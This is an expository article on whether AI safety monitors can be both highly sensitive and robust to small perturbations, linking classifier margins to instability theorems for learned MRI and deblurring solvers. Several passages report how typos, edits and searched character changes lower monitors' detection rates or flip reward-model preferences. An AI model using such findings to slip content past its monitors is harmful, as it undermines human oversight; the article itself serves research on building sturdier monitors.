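# Can a safety monitor be both highly sensitive and robust to small perturbations?

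## What a safety monitor does, and what sensitive and robust mean

A safety monitor is a learned function that reads a text, an image or the output of an AI model and returns a score for how harmful it looks. If the score reaches a threshold set by the operator, the monitor flags the item, which may then be blocked, reviewed by a person or logged. Companies run monitors on the requests people type into chatbots and on the chatbots' answers. They want a monitor to flag nearly everything harmful, and to give the same verdict when somebody makes a typo, rewords a sentence or shifts a few pixels. Mathematicians have proved that programs which reconstruct images from incomplete measurements become unstable once their accuracy passes a certain point. Whether monitors face a similar limit depends a good deal on the meanings of "sensitive" and "robust", which people use loosely.

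### From a score to an action

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free filtering service, uses one frame of a war film as an example. The service's model gives the frame thirteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. It flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. The developer then decides whether to hide the content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account that submitted it. OpenAI advises against blocking content automatically based on a score.

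Other operators fix the action in advance. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt if its estimated probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43, sends it for review if the classifier is too unsure of its label, and otherwise lets it through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier for dangerous biology flags a request to the company's Claude Fable 5 model, the system passes the request to a less capable model. Monitors can also watch what an AI agent does. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a monitor on the company's Astra model can pause a task and ask the user to review it, or stop the task.

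Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The detection rate means little alone, since a monitor that flags everything scores 100%, so researchers usually fix the false-positive rate and then measure the detection rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sets every monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) allows 5%, and at that setting its classifier flags 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers. The paper's comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model, shows why the fixed rate matters. The two models nearly tie on requests,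 at 88.8% and 88.5%, when measured by F1, a common score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. But at 5% false positives, DeepSeek's model flags only 46.6% of the harmful requests.

The evidence on monitors comes from work on classifiers, reward models and misuse monitors. A classifier assigns each input one of a few fixed labels. Much of the theory and many of the controlled experiments concern image classifiers, whose labels (cat, truck, the digit 7) have nothing to do with harm. These findings apply to a harm filter only to the extent that it resembles an image classifier.

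A reward model scores answers, and a developer uses the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. It usually has no threshold, and only the relative scores matter. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, therefore count it as a failure when a small change lifts the worse of two answers above the better one. The training process itself exploits a reward model's errors, because the model being trained drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates.

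A misuse monitor is a classifier that checks the traffic to and from a deployed AI model. Karne lists the common designs: text classifiers fine-tuned to label a request safe or unsafe, language models that reason over a written policy, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. A language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe is called a guard model. Some users try to get past these monitors, so a monitor's worst-case behaviour matters as well as its average behaviour.

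### Two meanings of "sensitive"

A monitor can be called sensitive in two senses. The first is a high detection rate, as in a medical test that picks up most of the people who have the disease. The second is discrimination, the ability to score two nearly identical items differently when one is harmful and the other is not, much as a sensitive scale registers a difference of a milligram.

The number of characters changed in a sentence is a poor guide to whether its meaning has changed. Suppose a recipe website has a filter for food-safety mistakes. "Leave the cooked chicken out for 2 hours" is ordinary advice, but "Leave the cooked chicken out for 20 hours" could make a family ill. The sentences differ by only one character, but a filter that can tell safe advice from dangerous advice has to score them differently. "Once the chicken is done, let it stand at room temperature for twenty hours"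 gives the same dangerous advice in mostly different words, so the filter should flag it too.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) sets out a scheme for testing language software, with a separate test for each case. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as a typo, and a directional expectation test makes one that should. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) covers pairs like the 2 and the 20 hours. Experts make small edits that change the right answer, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. The paper calls adversarial examples, where the model's decision changes but the right answer does not, "almost the methodological opposite". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) covers pairs that differ only in wording. It uses about 10,000 prompts, built in clusters of close paraphrases, to find harmless requests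 that a model accepts in one phrasing and refuses in another.

Developers also train filters to tell similar sentences apart. An earlier version of OpenAI's filter tended to flag sentences as hateful merely for mentioning certain groups. The company filled templates such as "X is selfish" with either an ethnic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which makes it safe. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that training on 69,000 such synthetic examples raised the filter's average precision-recall score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

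A monitor can have a high detection rate yet barely distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked nearly all biology queries, dangerous or not. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on a rewritten set of rules, and in its tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier's improved ability to distinguish harmless questions from subtly different dual-use ones, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. That may well be right, but a more permissive boundary would also reduce diversions, and the announcement doesn't include detection rates that would help distinguish the two explanations.

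### Stability and the robust detection rate

Stability means that a small change to the input changes the output only a little. If the recipe filter scores a sentence 0.90 and the same sentence with a typo 0.88, it is stable there; if the typo lowers the score to 0.30, it is not. Stability doesn't depend on whether the score is right, so a filter that returns 0.10 for every sentence is perfectly stable but useless. In *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, Liu (2026) separates the chance that a prediction stays the same after a change from the chance that it is still correct, and warns that researchers who confuse such definitions can make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

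The robust detection rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor still flags after the worst allowed change. Researchers call the set of allowed changes the perturbation set, Δ. Suppose the recipe filter flags 95 of 100 dangerous sentences, and Δ contains every way of altering up to two characters that leaves the advice the same. If at least one such alteration pushes the score below the threshold for 30 of those 95, the detection rate is 95% and the robust detection rate is 65%. With score f and threshold τ, the detection rate is the probability that f(x) ≥ τ for a harmful item x, and the robust detection rate is the probability that f(x′) ≥ τ for every x′ that Δ allows in place of x. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) applies the same worst-case idea to classifiers in general, taking for each input the largest loss that any change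 in Δ can cause. Experimenters can rarely try every change, and a rate from an incomplete search is an upper bound because the search may have missed changes that get past the monitor.

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep the scoring function is. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The global constant covers all inputs, and the local constant covers only those near a given input. If one edit raises a sentence's score from 0.20 to 0.90, the local constant there is at least 0.70 per edit. The global constant is then also at least 0.70, even if edits elsewhere change the score by no more than 0.01.

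A small global constant guarantees that a few edits cannot change a score much. With a constant of 0.05 per edit and a threshold of 0.50, a sentence that scores 0.90 stays flagged through any eight edits, because they can lower its score by at most 0.40. But the chicken sentences are one edit apart, so the same constant means their scores can differ by at most 0.05, whatever the training data contained about chicken. The threshold could still fall between them, for example if they scored 0.48 and 0.53, but then one innocent typo might move either sentence across the threshold.

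A filter that gives 0.12 to both the 2-hour and the 20-hour inputs makes an over-invariance error, because its output stays the same although a small change has altered the input's meaning. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) treats this as the complement of the better-known error, in which the output jumps although nothing meaningful has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call these jumps "sensitivity-based" errors, even though sensitivity is a desirable property in a medical test.

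### Why the choice of perturbation set matters

To measure a robust detection rate, researchers must first decide what Δ contains. For images, they most often allow any shift whose size, by some fixed measure, stays under a limit ε. Tsipras and colleagues do this too, but note that the right Δ depends on the domain. For text, *CERT-ED* (2024) uses edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into another, and distinguishes character changes, word changes and rewrites of whole sentences. Paraphrases have no such measure, so somebody has to judge whether each one keeps the original meaning.

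Measuring perturbations too crudely also causes problems. If Δ contains every single-character edit, it includes changing "2 hours" to "20 hours", and a filter whose verdict never changes within Δ must get one of the two sentences wrong. Liu calls a change relevant if it alters the true label and irrelevant if it does not, and only irrelevant changes belong in a test of stability. In practice, it is hard to separate the two perfectly, even for typos. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) used an AI judge to check whether language models still read a prompt as the same request after typos were added. The judge agreed that they did in 94.6% of 594 cases, so the supposedly harmless change may have mattered in the other 5.4%.

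David and colleagues' main experiment shows how much a monitor's apparent robustness can depend on the kind of typo. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to detect malicious prompts, and set the threshold at a 1% false positive rate. One test added about three ordinary typos to each message, mostly near the end. The other put a typo in every second word. The table gives the change in detection rate, in percentage points.

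| How the probe reads the message | About three slips | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Plain average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |

The plain average looks like the best of the three designs on the slips alone, but it is the worst on the heavier typos. The edits followed a fixed recipe, without searching for the most damaging version, so the true worst case could be lower in every cell. A paper could also label both columns "typos". The software catalogue *perturber* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by giving fixed names to 68 kinds of text change, so that researchers can tell whether two studies ran the same test.

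Training a model to withstand one kind of change may do little to protect it against another. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, then searched for simple character and word edits that would raise a rejected answer's score above the preferred one's. The search succeeded in 93.3% of cases against the ordinary model and 92.7% against the trained one. Because the search could take up to 512 steps, the small difference between these rates is better evidence about transfer than the high rates are about everyday typos. With images, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that robustness to one type of distortion sometimes hurts robustness to others, and *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines pairs of perturbations for which robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other.

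### The question the theorems raise

An inverse problem means recovering an unknown x from measurements y = Ax + e, where A is the measuring process and e is noise. For example, a scanner solves one when it reconstructs an image of the body from a small number of readings. The theorems show that if a learned solver recovers fine detail too well, its output must change greatly in response to some small changes in y. A monitor is also a learned function, and its operators also want both fine distinctions and steady outputs, which raises the question of whether the theorems apply to it.

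If "sensitive" refers to the detection rate, the question is whether a monitor with a fixed false-positive rate can flag nearly all harmful items and still flag them after the worst change in Δ. If it refers to discrimination, the question is whether the recipe filter can score 2 hours and 20 hours far apart and still barely change its score when "chicken" is misspelt.

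## The proof that accurate inverse solvers are unstable

The proofs of the inverse-problem theorems are short and apply to any continuous solver, whether or not it is a neural network. They rely on pairs of images that differ a lot but produce nearly the same measurements.

### What the measurements leave out

For a scanner, the x in y = Ax + e is a list of pixel values, and A is a matrix that turns them into measurements. If an image has only two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, pixels of 3 and 5 give a reading of 8, and so do pixels of 4 and 4. The reading stays the same whenever one pixel increases by as much as the other decreases. A maps these changes to zero, and the set of all changes that A maps to zero is called the kernel of A.

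Medical scanners often have very large kernels, because operators skip measurements to speed up the scan. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; final version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) gives the example of an MRI scan that takes a quarter of the full set of measurements. The image has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and the scanner supplies 16,384 measurements, so the kernel has 49,152 dimensions. Three quarters of the independent ways the image can vary therefore don't affect the measurements, and the solver has to fill them in using assumptions about what such images look like. A mathematician states these assumptions explicitly in a model-based method, while a learned solver picks them up from example images.

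Recovering an image can also be sensitive to noise when the matrix has no kernel. Suppose the two-pixel scanner takes a second reading, equal to one hundredth of the difference between the pixels. The two readings then determine the image exactly, at least in principle. But pixels of 3 and 5 give readings of 8 and −0.02, while pixels of 4 and 4 give 8 and 0, so noise of only 0.02 can make one image's readings match the other's. A matrix like this is called ill-conditioned. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along certain perpendicular directions, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest is its condition number, which here is 100. Blurring a photograph similarly leaves broad shapes almost intact but nearly erases fine texture. A program that restores the texture has to amplify what little remains, which also amplifies the noise.

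### Why two good reconstructions make a solver steep

Write Ψ for the solver and ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between two images. Theorem 4.5 of Gottschling and colleagues makes three assumptions, all with the same small number η:

- From the clean measurements of x, the solver returns an image less than η away from x.
- It does equally well on x′.
- The measurements of x and x′ differ by at most η.

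Then the local Lipschitz constant of Ψ around the measurements of x is at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η.

Each output lies within η of the correct image, so the two outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart. The two inputs are at most η apart, and dividing the output distance by the input distance gives the bound. For example, if the images are a distance of 1 apart and η is 0.01, the outputs differ by at least 0.98 and the inputs by at most 0.01, so the constant is at least 98. A measurement error of 0.01 can therefore change the reconstruction by about as much as the whole difference between the two images.

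Two images are enough, so a single such pair in the training set makes the solver unstable if training drives the error on both close to zero. The theorem also covers a solver that performs inconsistently, recovering x well but returning something far from x when it receives the measurements of a very similar image. (Anders Hansen, one of the authors, has a separate result with other colleagues about classifiers.)

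The formula uses η for both the solver's error and the gap between the measurements, which hides how much each contributes. If the error is at most a and the gap is g, the same two steps give a constant of at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2a)/g. For images a distance of 1 apart and a gap of 0.01, a perfect solver gives 100, an error of 0.01 gives 98, and an error of 0.25 gives 50. So most of the steepness comes from the small gap, and even a moderately accurate solver has it. Gottschling and colleagues describe the instability as growing without limit as performance improves, but this happens only if the solver also recovers pairs of images whose measurements are ever closer together.

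When the difference between x and x′ lies entirely in the kernel, the solver receives the same input for both. It can return only one answer, so however steep the solver is, its error on at least one of the two images must be at least half the distance between them.

### False details

A solver can avoid steepness by treating two images with similar measurements as the same image, but then it gets at least one of them wrong. Suppose it correctly reconstructs a brain scan with a small tumour that leaves almost no trace in the measurements. The same brain without the tumour produces nearly identical measurements, so a stable solver returns nearly the same picture, tumour included. Radiologists and engineers call such a realistic but false detail a hallucination. In the terms used for monitors, it is an over-invariance error.

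Gottschling and colleagues quantify this effect. Suppose the detail changes the measurements by at most δ, and a solver with Lipschitz constant L reconstructs the image containing the detail to within δ. Then the solver's output for the detail-free image lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail, even if noise of size δ disturbs the measurements. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the output is within 0.03 of the wrong image. A smaller L tightens this bound, so smoothing a solver doesn't protect it from false details.

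To demonstrate the effect, they trained a network on about 1,200 brain images, using 20% of the full measurements. They had added two drawings to one of the images: a thumb, which leaves a clear trace in the measurements, and a Mickey Mouse, which they designed to lie in the kernel. When given the same brain without either drawing, the network added the mouse but not the thumb. This confirms the mechanism but gives little indication of how often it occurs, since patients don't have lesions designed to be invisible to the scanner. Their examples from other networks for MRI and microscopy are more informative, because those networks produced realistic false structures from noise-free, unaltered test data.

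A further theorem shows that any solver that does well on a finite training set will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger classes of images, as long as the training images rarely come up. The result is limited because the proof constructs each class after the solver is fixed, by adding nearly invisible details to a training image. Whether real brain scans form such a class is an empirical question. The theorem also shows that an algorithm with full knowledge of the class can avoid these errors by choosing a different network for each input.

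### How common the harmful changes are

Gottschling and colleagues prove that ordinary random noise can produce harmful perturbations. The solver is continuous, so if one perturbation does serious damage, every perturbation close enough to it does almost the same damage. These perturbations fill a small ball, and random noise that can take any value has some chance of landing in it.

However, a probability above zero can still be negligible, especially in a space with 16,384 dimensions. The paper also proves that for some Gaussian noise, with a mean no larger than η, the probability of failure is as close to 1 as one likes. But that mean may point directly towards the harmful perturbation, and there is no reason to expect this of ordinary scanner noise. The paper notes that this result doesn't specify the noise's variance, but shows that under stricter conditions, similar failures can occur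 with a variance that shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows.

Their tests on two published MRI networks give a better idea of the practical risk. Ordinary noise with an average of zero caused DeepMRI-net, a network for heart scans, to delete a feature of the image. Another network, AUTOMAP, produced obvious artefacts when the noise was centred on a perturbation computed to do the most damage to a different image. So an attacker would not need to know the patient's scan in advance, and a systematic error in the equipment could cause similar damage without being matched to that scan. The deleted feature is arguably the more worrying failure, because the resulting image looks normal.

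### The same conflict without a kernel

Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, study problems such as deblurring, where there are at least as many measurements as unknowns and A has full rank, so that only the zero image lies in its kernel. They define η as the solver's largest error on noise-free measurements, over all images that count as possible, and call 1/η its accuracy. For perturbations e up to a size ε, they define the stability constant as the largest value of

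(error with the perturbation − η) / ‖e‖.

A solver is stable up to ε if this constant is below 1, which means that the error never exceeds η by as much as the size of the perturbation. The stability radius is the largest ε for which this holds. Because the definition subtracts η, inaccurate solvers can satisfy it easily. For example, a solver that returns the same average image for every input is stable at any noise level, like the food-safety filter that gives every sentence the same score.

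Their main theorem is that the stability constant is at least (‖A†e‖ − 2η)/‖e‖ for any perturbation e that turns the measurements of one possible image into those of another. A† is the pseudo-inverse of A, which maps a change in the measurements to the change in the image that would cause it. If A is ill-conditioned, some tiny e corresponds to a huge change in the image.

Suppose the smallest singular value is s = 0.01 and the perturbation has size 0.1. A shrinks changes along its weakest direction to a hundredth of their size, so there are two images, x and x′, that are 10 apart while their measurements are only 0.1 apart. Adding that difference to the measurements of x gives exactly the measurements of x′. The solver then returns an image within η of x′, which is at least 10 − η from x. Stability requires this error to be less than η + 0.1, so 10 − η must be less than η + 0.1, which means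 η must be greater than 4.95.

With general values, the condition becomes ε/s − η < η + ε, or η > εC(A)/2, where C(A) = (1 − s)/s. Turned round, it gives a stability radius of at most 2η/C(A), provided that s is below 1. Halving the error on clean data halves the largest noise level at which the solver could possibly be stable. (In the 2022 preprint by Evangelista and colleagues, the last inequality in the proof points the wrong way, but the journal version has it right.)

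An error of 4.95 may be serious or trivial, depending on how it is spread across the image. In a 256 × 256 image with brightness values from 0 to 1, it could be an error of about 0.02 in every pixel, which few people would notice. It could also be about 25 pixels that are black instead of white, enough to hide a small lesion or create a false one.

The bound on the radius assumes that every grid of numbers counts as an image, including pure static. Real photographs seldom differ only by the fine patterns that a blur suppresses most. If a solver has to handle only photographs, the theorem still applies, but only to perturbations that change one photograph's measurements into another's, and these may be much less damaging.

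### What the experiments measured

Evangelista and colleagues tested their theory on 3,614 blurred greyscale patches from photographs, training on 2,503 and testing on the rest. One network, trained without noise, scored 0.986 on a noise-free test image by SSIM, a similarity index on which 1 means identical. When they added faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, the score fell to 0.065. The blurred, noisy input scored 0.817, so the network made the image much worse.

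They compared this network with several alternatives. One ran a few steps of a classical solver before the network to dampen noise. Another trained the network on noisy inputs. A third trained it to imitate Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that fits the data less closely to make the answer more stable. The table converts their accuracy figures into errors.

| Solver | Largest error without noise | Noise added in the test | Stability constant |
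|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without noise | 8.3 | 0.01 | 36.7 |
| The same, with a damping step in front | 16.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Network trained with noise | 14.1 | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Network trained to imitate Tikhonov | 21.7 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Tikhonov regularisation | 21.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

The most accurate solver is also the only unstable one. Noise of 0.01 in each pixel has a total size of about 2.6, so a constant of 36.7 means the largest error rose from 8.3 to roughly 100. But stability required only a fairly small loss of accuracy in this experiment. Training with noise raised the largest clean error by about 70% and cut the stability constant by a factor of roughly 400, even though the test noise was stronger. The constant was still below 1, at 0.84, when the test noise was five times the training level.

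These figures are better evidence of instability than of stability. The definition uses the worst perturbation, but the researchers drew random noise 20 times for each image. A constant of 36.7 from random noise shows that the first network is fragile, but a deliberate search might find values much higher than 0.09 for the third.

Gottschling and colleagues ran such a search on three networks of the same design. They trained one without noise, one with a little noise and one with a lot, using 25,000 images of ellipses and about 17% of the full MRI measurements. For each of 10 images, they looked for the most damaging perturbation at sizes up to 8% of the image's. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with heavy noise was the least accurate and the most stable. They also added the word "SIAM" to a test image, although none of the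 networks had seen text in training. The heavy-noise network lost the word and the other two recovered it. A little noise in training improved stability without erasing the fine detail, though one word in one image is weak evidence about detail in general.

### How some solvers escape

Model-based methods can avoid the problem if A meets certain conditions, as Gottschling and colleagues explain in an appendix. The best-understood case involves sparse images, which a suitable transform, such as a wavelet transform, can describe with only a few non-zero coefficients. The solver picks the image whose coefficients have the smallest total size among all those that fit the measurements to within the noise. The condition on A is the robust null space property, which roughly requires any change to the image that barely affects the measurements to be spread over many coefficients. Two sparse images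 differ in only a few coefficients, so their measurements must differ noticeably.

Under this condition, the solver's error is at most a constant C₁ times a measure of how far the image is from sparse, plus another constant C₂ times the noise level. So if a sparse image x and another image satisfy the assumptions of the instability theorem, they are at most (C₁ + C₂ + 1)η apart. If C₁ + C₂ + 1 is 20 and η is 0.01, they are at most 0.2 apart. The theorem remains true, but the two images in the earlier example, which were a distance of 1 apart, can no longer satisfy its assumptions.

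This protection depends on the scanner and the images fitting the assumptions. When an image isn't sparse enough, the reconstruction gets worse, but the errors are usually recognisable wavelet artefacts rather than a plausible tumour. Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that some studies have found sparse methods vulnerable to worst-case noise too.

Learned solvers may avoid instability in the same way. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks on several tasks, including real MRI data. They searched for the perturbation of each size that caused the largest error, and ran the same search against total-variation minimisation, a classical method with proven robustness. In every task, they found the learned solvers at least as robust as the classical one. They criticise earlier reports of instability for testing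 attacks only on learned methods, and suspect that training on noise-free data caused much of the instability. Adding random noise to the training measurements was an effective remedy.

I don't think the two sides disagree as much as their titles suggest.

The three-network experiment by Gottschling and colleagues closely follows one by Genzel and colleagues and uses the same network design and training procedure. Genzel and colleagues present adding noise during training as a cure for instability, while Gottschling and colleagues point out that it reduces accuracy. The robust networks do not contradict the theorem, which restricts only solvers that recover two different images from nearly equal measurements. Genzel and colleagues suggest that their networks may have adapted to the kernel, and they explicitly do not claim that every learned method is stable. Their search for harmful perturbations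 could also have missed worse ones, although they restarted it several times and kept the worst result.

*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches in a system called ACID. ACID reconstructs an image with a network, makes it sparser, and computes what the scanner would have measured from that image. It then uses the mismatch with the real measurements to correct the image, and repeats the cycle until the image is satisfactory. In tests with 50 CT projections or 10% of the MRI measurements, ACID recovered small inserted text that the network alone had blurred or lost, and it withstood tiny perturbations better than either the network or the sparse method.

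The correction step can remove only errors that show up in the measurements. Wu and colleagues assume that a well-designed and well-trained network keeps errors in the kernel small. That may be reasonable for images like those in the training set, but the theorems on false details call it into question. Gottschling and colleagues also point out that forcing a reconstruction to agree with the measurements does not, by itself, prevent either kind of failure.

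Stability also depends on the amount of noise. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that networks can give very robust solutions, relative to the noise, when the noise is high. According to the paper, stable and highly accurate solutions appear to be out of reach even for linear problems. These findings are consistent because a solver for very noisy data has no reason to amplify faint differences in the data, which would make it unstable.

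### Limits that engineers can compute

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of false details to non-linear measuring processes and tries to calculate how much ambiguity a particular scanner leaves. The ambiguity comes from the different realistic images that could have produced the same measurements, allowing for noise. If two of those images are a distance of 1 apart, any single answer is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The largest such distance over all measurements is the worst-case kernel size. A solver that returns only realistic images that fit the measurements can't add a false detail larger than this, because its answer and the truth are both among the images that could have produced the measurements.

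Iagaru and colleagues also prove that an overly stable solver will transfer small false details from one image to another. Their algorithms estimate the unavoidable error from sample images, without needing the true image behind a scan. They test these algorithms on MRI, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. If the samples leave out a rare disease, the estimates will miss the ambiguity it creates. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) likewise develops computable limits on accuracy.

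Clinical evidence suggests that the problem persists. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned method for reconstructing faster MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, yet new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of them. In two patients, the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions. The study compared accelerated scans using the learned method with standard scans, so its figures don't separate the effect of the network from that of taking fewer measurements.

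## When the inverse-problem argument applies to a monitor

The instability theorem for solvers requires only two nearby inputs whose correct outputs are far apart. Any function that gets both outputs right has to be steep between those inputs. The measuring matrix matters only because it produces such pairs. A monitor has the same problem if some harmful input lies very close to a harmless one.

### What one close pair forces

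Take a monitor that flags an input when its score f is above 0. A harmful input has to score at least +1 and a harmless one at most −1, and the distance between them is d. The scores differ by at least 2, so the Lipschitz constant is at least

2/d.

The two chicken sentences are one edit apart, so the constant is at least 2 per edit. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon et al., 2019) makes the same point about classifiers in general. If two training examples with different labels are very close, a network that makes no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

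A similar bound holds for whole classes. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) replaces d with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the items of one class would have to move to match the other. This average is never smaller than the distance between the closest pair, so the bound is weaker. Two classes can be far apart on average and still contain one close pair that makes the function steep.

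The figure 2/d depends on the arbitrary choice of +1 and −1. Dividing every score by 10 divides the Lipschitz constant by 10 without changing any verdict. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this fact to argue that a classifier with a small constant can still have complicated boundaries. They trained a network with a constant of at most 1 on images with random labels, and it still reached 99.96% accuracy. A solver's output can't be rescaled this way, because it has to be the image itself.

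Safety margins avoid the problem of units. An input's safety margin is the largest change it can undergo, in any direction, without changing the monitor's verdict. The monitor flags everything within the harmful input's margin and nothing within the harmless input's margin, so the two regions can't overlap. The margins therefore add up to at most d, and they can't both exceed d/2.

Edits come in whole numbers, so the two margins, measured in edits, add up to at most d − 1. For the chicken sentences, d = 1, so both margins are zero and some single edit can change each verdict.

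An operator can divide the distance between a harmless sentence and a harmful one unevenly. If they are six edits apart, the monitor could keep flagging the harmful sentence through any five edits, but then a single edit could get the harmless one flagged. This may suit a misuse monitor. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) observes that users have little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. They do make typos, though, and some would trigger the monitor.

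Sending doubtful inputs to a reviewer also helps. The monitor then only has to avoid passing altered versions of the harmful input and flagging altered versions of the harmless one, so it can withstand changes of almost d to either input, instead of d/2. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that review can at most double the margin. Given a detector that withstands changes of size ε by rejecting suspicious inputs, he constructs a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 without rejecting any, although running it would take too much computation to be practical. People still have to judge the inputs that the monitor neither passes nor flags.

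The distance between a dangerous sentence and a safe one is only a stand-in for whether some text is an allowed version of both. On most keyboards the letter p is next to the 0, so "2p hours" could be a mistyped "20 hours" or "2 hours" with a stray letter. If the perturbation set includes both slips, the recipe filter has to flag the sentence as a version of the dangerous advice and pass it as a version of the safe advice, which is impossible. If no text is an allowed version of both sentences, a filter can classify them and all their versions correctly, even if the two sentences differ by one character.

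### A function that reaches the limit

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a classifier can reach the limit of d/2. They call data r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. For a monitor, their function is

f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r,

where D₋(x) is the distance from x to the nearest harmless input and D₊(x) is the distance to the nearest harmful one.

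If x is harmful, D₊(x) is zero and D₋(x) is at least 2r, so the score is at least +1. If x is harmless, the score is at most −1 for the same reason. Moving x by a distance δ changes each of the two distances by at most δ, so it changes their difference by at most 2δ and the score by at most δ/r. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/r. Any change smaller than r lowers a harmful input's score by less than 1, which keeps it above the threshold. (The theorem includes changes of exactly r, but these can bring the score to 0, which is a tie.)

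If the closest pair is exactly d = 2r apart, the constant 1/r equals 2/d and the margin r equals d/2. This is the smallest constant possible under the two-point argument, and the largest equal margin possible for the two classes. For example, if every harmful text is at least 10 edits from every harmless one, then r is 5 and the score changes by at most 0.2 per edit. A harmful text that starts at +1 still scores at least 0.2 after any four edits.

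So steepness causes a conflict only if the perturbations are large compared with the separation. But using the formula requires knowing the distance to every possible harmful and harmless input, which nobody does. Lassance and colleagues show that if a rule gives each input the label of the nearest training example, its verdict on a training example won't change under any perturbation smaller than half the smallest distance between differently labelled examples. That rule is easy to build, but it can be wrong about new inputs. Whether ordinary training finds functions like Yang and colleagues' is a separate question.

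### How far apart real inputs are

Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and a selection of larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet). The distance between two images is the largest difference at any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table lists the smallest distance between differently labelled training images and the attack size that researchers usually test. The last column is half the separation divided by the attack size, so a figure above 1 means a classifier could be both robust and accurate.

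| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest separation | Half the separation ÷ attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The test images were slightly further from training images with a different label than training images with different labels were from each other. So when a classifier fails on these test images under an attack of the usual size, it is not because the classes are too close together.

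The figures exclude a few images. SVHN contained one image twice with different labels and one very noisy image, and the researchers removed these three from the 73,257. They also found three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. Removing such images is reasonable if the labels are mistakes, but a single pair of identical images with different labels would reduce the measured separation to zero, and no classifier can get both right.

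The measurements also cover only samples, and a larger collection can contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues warn that tidy benchmarks may create a false sense of security. The labels are also uncertain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that over a third of CIFAR-10 images received conflicting labels when people annotated them again. Separation does not predict which training works best, either. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth as large as the separation suggests.

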